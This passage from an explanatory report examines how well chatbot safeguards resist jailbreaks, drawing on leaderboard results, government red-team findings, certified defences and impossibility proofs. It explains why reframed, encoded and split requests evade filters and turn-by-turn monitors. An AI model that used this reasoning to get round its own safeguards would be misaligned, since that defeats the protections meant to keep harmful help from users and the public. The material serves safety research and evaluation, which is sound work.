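For s = 0.3%, this is about 5%. A search that finds nothing is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 0.3% of combinations working. Among the more than 100 million valid combinations, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could therefore remain. The real number may be zero, especially since the expert-guided attacks failed too. (The calculation is approximate because the program drew equally from 23 main strategies instead of from all combinations.)

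This collection leaves out other attacks, including those that adapt to the chatbot's replies. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore describes the test as a floor. Simple public techniques can break a chatbot that fails, and a patient attacker may still break one that passes.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government-backed body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, has found universal jailbreaks in models that passed FAR.AI's test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI provided, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the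 final version.

The institute's results for GPT-5.6 were similar. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

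These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros because the two organisations tested different things. FAR.AI tried 1,500 prepared attacks, while the institute's experts focused on one system and could presumably change their approach after each failure. FAR.AI also sent only direct chat requests, with at most a few scripted follow-ups, whereas the institute's jailbreaks worked on long tasks where the model uses tools. Such tasks may give an attacker more opportunities because they involve many steps that look harmless on their own.

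FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol later, in mid-July after the model's release, so it was attacking safeguards that OpenAI had already strengthened in response to the institute's findings. Those measures may have stopped some of FAR.AI's attacks too, but blocking one jailbreak doesn't necessarily block the next. The institute succeeded in every round, which suggests that earlier fixes didn't block other jailbreaks.

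Davies reported a similar pattern in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's wider work with the leading developers. His team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, although the attacks had become much harder to find. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed the improvement in resistance to dedicated investment in safeguards.

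### Cost and time

When every system eventually fails, the effort needed to break it is more informative than whether someone succeeded. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute measures progress partly by how long its red teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI instead estimates the cost in dollars.

The $58 and $278 in the table are averages, FAR.AI's spending on each chatbot divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants only one and stops after finding it:

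cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents. An attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, and 20% of the candidates do well enough to get the full test of 103 attempts, which includes the first eight. That averages 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 100 is a universal jailbreak, finding one takes about 2,700 attempts and costs $54. These numbers are invented, except for the eight requests and the 103 attempts. The full calculation also gives a higher cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, because they represent fewer separate weaknesses.

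The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumptions. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement puts it at $24. The estimate is $206 for an attacker who stops after one success, and $954 if that attacker skips the quick screening. Timm and colleagues found the same ranking of chatbots under every set of assumptions they tried, so the figures are more useful for comparing chatbots than as actual prices.

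When the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues calculated the cost as if about three attacks had succeeded. If three successes were expected on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. This gives the same lower limit of $14,200 for every chatbot and domain where they found no universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. A larger search that also found nothing would raise the limit, even if the chatbots stayed the same.

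Time has similar problems as a measure. An attack that takes a government team with years of practice six hours might take a beginner weeks, or the beginner might never succeed. Those six hours also aren't directly comparable with the 1,700 hours that participants spent on Anthropic's latest classifiers, because that total combines the work of many people with different skills.

Both measures describe the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak. A cost of $14,200 would deter a curious teenager, but a criminal group could easily afford it. If the person who finds the jailbreak publishes it, everyone else can use it for almost nothing until the developer responds. The time a developer takes to detect and block a new jailbreak also matters, and a test that ends with the first success doesn't measure it.

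### Rating individual jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft from November 2026, rates individual cybersecurity jailbreaks instead of chatbots. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The two capability scores measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the two ease scores measure how likely people are to find and use it.

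| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing models or tools offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort to automate a task |
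| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence because it limits how low or high the rating can be. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic might score 0 for capability gain, since criminals already sell this service. Tom's Hardware notes that the score could be higher if the model enabled a better attack than those on sale.

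FAR.AI's results don't provide enough information for such a rating. The successful attacks used public building blocks, which suggests a high score for ease of discovery, but nobody measured whether the answers gave an attacker anything new. The UK institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 would probably score high for capability gain and scope, because they supported several kinds of work with little apparent loss of ability. They would score lower for ease of discovery because experts had to develop them.

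Because the score compares a jailbreak with existing models and tools, it depends partly on competitors' safeguards. If Grok 4.5 is easy to jailbreak and gives the same help, a jailbreak for a better-protected chatbot adds little and may receive a low score. This makes sense for judging the harm one more jailbreak would cause, but it could make a developer's own weaknesses look less serious than they are. The Forum invited comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

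### Newer models

The leaderboard covers models available in July 2026, and several now have successors. FAR.AI plans to update it with each major release. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also runs private tests for AI developers, launched its own public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks. The company says it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests. The most prominent figures in the tracker measure other problems, however. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, failed 2.3% of the time in a test of prompt injection, where the user is the victim rather than the attacker. That result doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Argon resists a reframed request better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

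Rankings by F5, another security company, suggest that the order can change quickly. In August, F5 (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, much as FAR.AI had. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5 uses its own attacks and scoring, so this doesn't show how Grok 4.7 would do on FAR.AI's test. Still, FAR.AI's July result for Grok 4.5 shouldn't be applied to Grok 4.7 without a new test.

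## Can resistance to reframing be guaranteed?

Tests can show that 1,500 attacks failed, but the next one might still work. Some researchers have therefore looked for a *certificate*, a proof that a defence holds against every attack within a stated class, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The class must be defined precisely enough to allow a proof, for example as "the harmful request followed by at most 20 extra tokens". A certificate gives no information about attacks outside its class.

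Researchers designed the early certificates for chatbots with GCG and similar attacks in mind. GCG leaves the harmful request intact and appends a string of gibberish, so a defence can try to delete or damage the string.

### Deleting the added text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) took the first approach with Erase-and-Check, an input filter built around an ordinary safety classifier. Suppose a user sends a plain request for a burglary lesson followed by 15 tokens of gibberish, which cause the classifier to misjudge the prompt. Erase-and-Check deletes the last token and runs the classifier again, then deletes the last two, and so on up to a limit *d*. If the classifier flags any of these versions, the system blocks the prompt. With *d* = 20, the fifteenth deletion leaves the original request. If the classifier recognises that request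 as harmful, the system blocks the prompt whatever the gibberish contains.

The theorem states this for a whole set of harmful requests. For every addition of up to *d* tokens,

share of attacked prompts flagged ≥ share of bare requests flagged

Kumar and colleagues could therefore certify the defence by testing the classifier on bare requests, without running any attacks. Llama 2, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller model, flagged all 120 in its test set. With up to 20 deletions, the Llama 2 version let through about 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 98%.

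The certificate requires far more checks when the extra tokens can be anywhere. For a 50-token prompt and a limit of 20 extra tokens, the system needs 21 checks if the extra tokens are all at the end, and about 800 if they form a single block in an unknown position. If they are scattered, the system has to try every combination, and even a limit of six takes about 18 million checks. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on short prompts, a limit of six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with the small classifier.

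### Damaging the added text

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on GCG's strings being fragile. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and has the chatbot answer every copy. A judge then labels each answer as harmful or not. If more than half are labelled harmful, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the rest, so a tie counts as safe.

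Let α be the probability that the random changes defeat the attack in any one copy. With ten copies, the vote succeeds if at least five of them defeat it:

P(vote succeeds) = Σ C(10, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)¹⁰⁻ᵗ, summed from t = 5 to 10

where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the ten copies. The table gives the result for several values of α, with one and 20 copies for comparison.

| Chance that one copy defeats the attack (α) | One copy | Ten copies | Twenty copies |
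|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 83% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Voting over more copies strengthens the defence if most copies defeat the attack, and weakens it if most don't.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails if at least *k* characters of the added string change, and works otherwise. Their attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Redrawing 10% of the prompt affects 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If eight changes are enough to break the attack, it fails on each copy about 78% of the time, and the vote succeeds about 99% of the time. If ten are needed, these figures drop to 39% and 34%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how many changes it takes to break the attack.

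GCG's strings are fragile enough for this defense to work. With more than six copies, the attack's success rate fell below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. However, the chatbot must generate an extra answer for every copy, and its answers are somewhat worse because it reads damaged text. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, with 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

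The proof also defines a harmful answer as one the judge labels harmful. If the judge wrongly classifies a burglary lesson as fiction, the system can return the lesson even when the vote counts as a success.

### Why reframed requests escape

A reframed request has no fragile string. A few typos in the request for the locksmith story don't change its meaning, and the chatbot will still understand it, as a person would. If the chatbot would have answered the original, it will probably answer every copy, so α is close to zero and the vote fails.

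Typos can even help the attacker, as they did with the most effective "Do Anything Now" prompt in Shen and colleagues' tests.

Erase-and-Check has a different problem, which is the number of checks that long prompts require. Some reframed prompts put a long description of a character before the bare request, and deleting the description would expose the request. But the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens, far beyond the limits that Kumar and colleagues tested. Finding a block of that length in an unknown position would take more than 150,000 checks. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless text in 10,000, independently each time, would block almost every long prompt.

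With unlimited computation, the system could try deleting every combination of words. It could then reduce the request for the locksmith story to "open a front door without the key", which the classifier might flag. But a novelist's request contains the same words, so the system would block the novelist too. It could also miss a poem about a stubborn door, because the poem might not contain the plain request in any combination of its words.

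These defences may still stop some reframed requests. SmoothLLM halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewords requests in plain language, on Vicuna and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, it cut the rate by a factor of 29. But these are test results, and the certificate doesn't cover them. In Penn ASSET Center's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, Robey describes social engineering attacks, in contrast to attacks that append a string, as "of notable concern".

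*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random typos with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, and again takes a vote. This does less damage to ordinary prompts and can remove gibberish completely. But a faithful paraphrase of the locksmith story still contains the request for the same lesson. A summary might make the request more obvious and so easier to refuse, but there is no proof that it will.

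### How far the newer certificates reach

SmoothLLM's assumption of a sharp cutoff is unrealistic even for GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. They therefore assume only that, once at least *k* characters of the added string have changed, the attack works with probability at most ε. This gives

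α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least *k* characters of the string are edited)

For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

After six changes, the attack's success rate is about 4.4%, so an operator who accepts ε = 5% can set *k* = 6. The rate levels off at 1.3%, so further changes never bring it to zero.

This describes GCG more accurately, but the result is less of a guarantee because the value of ε comes from measurements of known attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models. A new attack could have a much higher ε. If a request framed as a story works however many typos it contains, ε is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Kumarappan and Mehrotra expect PAIR to require a higher *k* than GCG, assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and leave changes of meaning to future work.

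Certified Semantic Smoothing, which Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, sounds closer to a guarantee against reframing. It makes many copies of the user's prompt, hides random tokens in each, and has a specially trained model vote on whether to refuse. Suppose an attacker changes a few tokens of a prompt that the model would have refused. Some copies will hide all the changed tokens, making them identical to copies of the original with the same tokens hidden, so the model's votes on them stay the same. If the original vote was clear enough, the prompt would still be refused even if the votes on all the other copies changed.

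In tests on a Llama 3 model with 70% of the tokens visible, the method cut the success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2% and that of TAP, which rewords requests, from 68.9% to 0.8%. Cheng and colleagues report that the certificate covered an average of 14.6 changed tokens for prompts attacked with GCG.

That figure is doubtful because the theorem and its proof don't match. Let ρ be the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden, and let the margin be the difference between the shares of copies voting for the winning and losing verdicts. The theorem requires

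margin > 1 − 2ρ

but the proof arrives at the stricter condition

margin > 2 × (1 − ρ)

With 70% of tokens visible, a single changed token is hidden in 30% of copies, so ρ = 0.3. The proof then requires a margin above 1.4, but even a unanimous vote has a margin of only 1. On this reading, the certificate covers no changes at that setting. With 10% visible, it could cover up to six changed tokens, but the model scored only 34.2% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 67.9% with 70% visible.

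Even if the reported distance were right, a paraphrase would usually lie outside it. The proof compares two prompts position by position and counts the tokens that differ. "How do I open a front door without the key?" and a request for the locksmith story differ at almost every position. Inserting one word at the start can be enough to exceed the distance, since it shifts every later token to a new position.

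The distance also measures meaning poorly when changes are small. "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a melon?" may differ by one token, yet a certificate that covers one changed token would require the same verdict on both. Both questions are shorter than 14 tokens, so a certificate that covered 14 changes to the first would require refusing every harmless question of the same length.

A certificate against reframing would need a distance measure that is small between requests for the same help and large between requests for different help. To compute that distance, a system would have to recognise what help the user wants in each prompt, and reframing disrupts that judgement.

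### An audit with reframed prompts

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 preprint, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested what happens when attacks don't meet the assumptions behind such defences. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, including role-plays, hypotheticals and paraphrases, from more than 40 public sources. Before testing, they predicted how each defence would fail. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, first without a defence and then with each of five defences.

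The other two of the five defences are Self-Denoised Smoothing and a perplexity filter. The first hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote over seven reconstructions. The second flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, which works well on gibberish.

| Defence | Attack success rate on Phi-4 | On Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
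| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

No defence made much difference on average. Erase-and-Check, which deletes text from the end of a prompt, had no effect on the attack success rate whether it removed about 40 tokens or nearly 200. No prompt reached the perplexity detector's threshold in 3,000 trials, because the prompts were fluent English. Self-Denoised Smoothing had the lowest average success rate, but it helped one vulnerable model and seemed to hurt the other. It masks parts of the prompt and has the model fill them in, and the most natural way to fill a gap in a role-play is with more of the same role-play.

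Without a defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 prompts, so the averages depend almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the choice of defence, at least for these prompts.

Pratap and colleagues argue that defences can make a model less safe, and their clearest example is the rise in attack success rate from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM. A difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but they made 30 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one such result. DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check is too large to be chance, but a filter that only blocks prompts shouldn't make more attacks succeed, so some other difference between the two tests probably caused it. The drop from 56% to 28% for Granite 4.1 with Self-Denoised Smoothing is also much too large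 to be chance.

They tested the sixth defence, a monitor that reads the conversation so far, separately on attacks that split a harmful goal across four messages. After each message, it updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + evidence of harm in the latest turn)

The monitor adds up the messages' scores, which can be negative, and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, scores of 1, 1.5 and 1 stop the conversation at the third message, but scores of −0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 leave the total close to zero. A theorem shows that this rule detects a change about as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided the scores are positive on average once the attack starts. An attack in which every message looks harmless does not meet that condition.

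In 6,000 conversations, 42.1% of the attacks succeeded, and the monitor flagged only 12.1% of those. It also flagged 15.1% of the conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded, though some of these alarms may have been justified because an attack was under way, even though it failed. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all the single prompts when it had no defence, but it failed in 75.7% of its conversations.

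The 42.1% can't be compared with the single-prompt results because the attacks were different. It also doesn't show whether the monitor helped, because the same attacks weren't tested without it. The monitor's original developers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, but they hadn't specified how to combine evidence from separate turns, so Pratap and colleagues added the running total themselves.

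An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers, and people checked only some of them. The attacks were non-adaptive, so a determined attacker might do better. The audit is good evidence that these particular defences don't stop reframed prompts, but it included no output filters, so it doesn't show how a reframed request would fare against a product that also checks its answers.

### Guarantees about the answer

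Existing certificates apply to sets of prompts, and reframing works by moving the request outside the set. A guarantee about the answer avoids this problem because it can hold for every possible prompt.

Resistance is easiest to guarantee for a chatbot that can only choose from pre-approved answers. A bank might write 500 answers about opening hours, lost cards and overdrafts, and use a language model only to pick the best one. A user can ask for the locksmith story, a poem or a hypothetical, but the reply will still be one of the 500 because the system can't produce any other text. Robey and colleagues mention an even more extreme "trivial defense", a model that never generates any output. A chatbot with pre-approved answers is more useful than that, but it can't write a story, help with an unfamiliar problem or do most of what people use ChatGPT for.

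Even here, the proof shows only that the answer is on the list. "Yes, that is safe" might be an approved answer to a question about a website, but it would be dangerous as a reply to someone asking about mixing medicines. If the list includes "yes" and "no", a user can also ask a series of questions. Twenty truthful yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so in principle a user could extract information that the list was never meant to provide. To rule this out, designers would have to check the possible conversations as well as the individual answers.

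A ban on an exact pattern leaves the chatbot much freer. The decoder applies a hard mask to every token that would complete the pattern, so the finished answer never contains it. This guarantee holds against role-play, gradual escalation and any other kind of prompt, provided the decoder accounts for every way of building the pattern from tokens and can end the answer if no permitted token remains.

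Banning a pattern during generation works well if the pattern itself needs protecting. A ban on a password prevents the chatbot from printing that exact password, although the chatbot could still print it backwards or describe it one character at a time. Burglary instructions have no fixed pattern, so a ban is as easy to get around as a blocklist.

### The gap between a cost model and harm

A learned *cost model* can cover more than a list of patterns. It is trained to give harmful answers a high score, or cost, and harmless ones a low score. The decoder has to keep the answer's cost below a maximum that the operator sets. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of LLMs at Inference-Time* (2025) presents a decoding method that is provably safe relative to such a model. In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability 1, which is stronger than its everyday meaning.

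The guarantee holds only relative to the cost model. Suppose the maximum cost is 0.2, and the model assigns 0.9 to a plain burglary lesson but 0.1 to the same lesson in the locksmith's story. The decoder can't output the plain version, but it can output the story without breaking the guarantee. The theorem is still correct, because it limits the assigned cost and not what a burglar could do with the answer.

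This gap can be large. In the earlier two-word example, when the judge missed half of the harmful answers that started with A, 39% of the answers from the constraint that looks ahead were harmful. If that judge were a cost model, all of those answers would satisfy the guarantee.

A better cost model would reduce this share, but it is hard to prove that it is good enough. If developers test it on 1,000 randomly chosen labelled answers and find no mistakes, its error rate on similar answers is probably below about 0.3%. That rate is an average over the kinds of answers in the sample, whereas the decoder's guarantee covers every prompt. Someone who keeps rewording a request may find a style in which the cost model is wrong most of the time.

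## Do impossibility proofs mean every safeguard can be bypassed?

A certificate proves that a defence holds, but other researchers have tried to prove that some attack will always get through. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) covers one such proof, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* covers another. Both headlines leave out the proofs' assumptions, which matter a great deal for a request like the locksmith story.

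### Programs, codes and fragments

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against filters that judge text by its meaning. One starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It says that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a certain behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. Chatbots can write programs, so no filter can identify all malware without making mistakes.

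To see why, suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. Someone could take any harmless program, add a final instruction to delete the files, and submit the result to the filter. The new program deletes the files only if the original program finishes. The filter could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do this.

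Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point out that malware is hard to detect in practice too. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't verify, though such a filter will block some harmless programs too. And most reframed requests don't involve a program, so whether the locksmith's scene explains how to open a lock depends on its words, not on whether a computation ends.

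The argument about codes is closer to real chatbots because it covers texts of limited length. Its assumptions are that the model can apply any code the user describes, that the filter has no information about which code the user has, and that an encoded harmful answer is still harmful if the user can decode it. Suppose the filter permits the sentence "The jam has set" and forbids a burglary lesson. Some code swaps the two, and a user with that code could decode the sentence into the lesson, so the filter has to forbid the sentence as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so the filter can be consistent only by forbidding everything or permitting everything.

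However, to set up a code in which one short sentence stands for the whole lesson, a user must already have the lesson. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text tends to look like gibberish, so a filter could block it for that reason alone. Models also make mistakes when they apply codes, although tools that run programs can help. Even when the code works, the answer may be worse. Anthropic found that Claude scored lower on a science test when its answers were disguised.

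Most importantly, the theorem covers only filters that read the answer alone. The user has to explain the code somewhere, and an exchange classifier can read that explanation together with the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this exception, as well as one for methods that use the model's internals. They still expect such filters to struggle with complicated coding instructions, because in general the only way to find out what they produce is to follow them.

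The theorem therefore applies to the conversation in which a jam jar stands for a lock, provided the filter checks only the answer. It doesn't apply to the locksmith story, which any reader can understand without decoding it.

The remaining argument concerns *Mosaic Prompts*, in which a user combines several permitted answers into a prohibited whole. It describes the harmful result w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, e_n)

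where e₁ to e_n are the pieces and S is the way they fit together. The user requests each piece in a separate conversation. The filter checks every piece, finds nothing wrong, and never sees S. Glukhov and colleagues use ransomware as an example because its individual functions also have ordinary uses.

In the most extreme version, a chatbot has only two permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks it to convert a prohibited text into zeros and ones and report one digit per conversation. A 600-token answer has about 2,400 characters, so at eight digits per character the user would need about 19,200 conversations. In principle, this works against any output filter that permits more than one answer, as long as the input filter doesn't block the instructions.

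Mosaic prompts also have a practical limit, because the user must know which pieces to request and how to combine them. In the extreme case, a user could get a chatbot to supply a text one letter at a time, but only by already knowing what the text says. How much the chatbot contributes therefore varies. A person who can divide a burglary into innocent questions about locks, tools and technique probably needs less help than one who can't.

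This argument applies to reframing more directly than the other two. It concerns splitting a request, which requires no code, special model or technical skill. A better classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because each answer is acceptable on its own.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, examine trained behaviour instead of filters. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

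P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the user has written anything. Safety training makes α small, but the prompt changes the weights because a model continues a text in the way the text began. A sentence that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ is evidence for P₋ and increases its weight.

Let β be the least that each sentence typical of P₋ adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋. After *n* such sentences, those odds have grown by a factor of roughly e^(β*n*). An exponential eventually overcomes any starting weight, however small, unless that weight is exactly zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

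(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Behaviour scores run from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the bad component's. If the system generates several answers and picks the best, the required length grows by ln(number of answers)/β.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) could be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. The table shows the formula's results for values in these ranges, with ε = 0.1.

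| Starting weight of the bad component | β | Answers to choose from | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 66 million | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 66 billion | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 in 66 million | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 66 million | 5 | 100 | 6 |

Making the bad component a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only about one sentence, and choosing the best of 100 answers lengthens it by no more than that.

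Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for the bad component, and used it to write prompts. Given these prompts, the original model began to behave badly after a few sentences, about as many as the formula predicted. A prompt that asked for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. β was also around five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the version without such training. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

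Eliciting bad behavior takes more effort in a conversation, because the model's early replies are usually good and each one becomes part of the text it continues, which strengthens P₊. The user has to write enough to outweigh those replies. This fits the design of the automated Crescendo attack, which deletes refusals from the conversation before trying again.

A small chance of bad behaviour is not enough for the theorem to apply. The bad component must also stay bad after every prompt, and the difference between the two components must not fade as the text gets longer. Nobody has extracted such components from a real model, which is why the experiment used a fine-tuned copy. The experiment tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, rather than technical instructions. The result also covers only the next sentence the model writes, which is long enough for an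 insult but too short to teach someone burglary.

Personas are the type of reframing that most closely matches the theorem. A prompt full of ordinary-language text typical of a character without rules makes more such text likely. But that kind of prompt is openly bad, so an input filter has a good chance of recognising it. The locksmith story, by contrast, is innocently worded, and the model may comply while treating it as ordinary fiction. The theorem doesn't establish whether this will succeed.

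### Hiding a request from a faster filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that some filters must fail. A revised version appeared as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). The proofs rely on a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve. Extra computers don't speed this up, because each step requires the result of the one before.

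A well-known version uses repeated squaring. In a toy example, the solver starts with 2, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, then does the same to each new remainder, for ten squarings in total. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

The maker of the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, only the remainder of 1,024 divided by 60 matters. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the number that replaces 77 is far too large for anyone else to factor, so everyone but the maker has to do all the squarings.

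The proof hides such a puzzle in the wording of an innocent prompt. In the earlier example of decoding, any random draw between 0.50 and 0.80 made the model write "tools". Someone who knows the model's probabilities can therefore see "tools" and work out that the draw was in that range. A longer text reveals more about the draws behind it, so the draws can carry a message:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
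2. A language model writes an ordinary prompt, but the attacker replaces its random draws with the puzzle and the encrypted request. These look random, so the prompt resembles any other the model might write.
3. The chatbot recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. An input filter that runs much faster than the chatbot doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

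The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions, both standard cryptographic tools, exist. If they do, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a chatbot and a set of harmful prompts that a filter much faster than the chatbot can't recognise. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that rewrite prompts, if the hidden message can survive the kinds of changes the filter makes.

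Unlike ordinary chatbots, the one in the proof is specially built to carry out step 3. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour "contrived". The theorem therefore shows that no fast input filter can protect every possible model, which is a much weaker claim than saying that every model has prompts its filter can't recognise.

Ball and colleagues give two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. A filter imposed from outside, without access to the model's internals, would need to work whatever the model does. Weaknesses that looked artificial have also led to real attacks, including a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In their small experiments, encoding generally helped jailbreak prompts get past two guard models.

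Their theorem about output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter can read both the prompt and the answer and run for longer than the chatbot. The proof hides a harmful message in the answer in the same way, but behind a puzzle that takes far longer to solve than the filter can run. The harm emerges later, when someone solves the puzzle or the consequences become clear.

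Ball and colleagues construct both the chatbot and the measure of harm for this result. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

A burglary lesson isn't like this, because a burglar must be able to read it. Even in the theorem about input filters, the chatbot decrypts the request and then answers it openly, so an output filter could still catch the harmful answer. A probe might also detect the decrypted request in the model's activations. The locksmith story contains no puzzle, so if a fast filter misjudges it, the cause is the filter's training or limited ability, not a cryptographic barrier.

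A realistic counterpart to the proof is Wei and colleagues' warning that a small filter may not be able to interpret everything a large model can. But this limit depends on the filter's capability, which developers can measure and improve.

### From Gödel's theorem to guardrails

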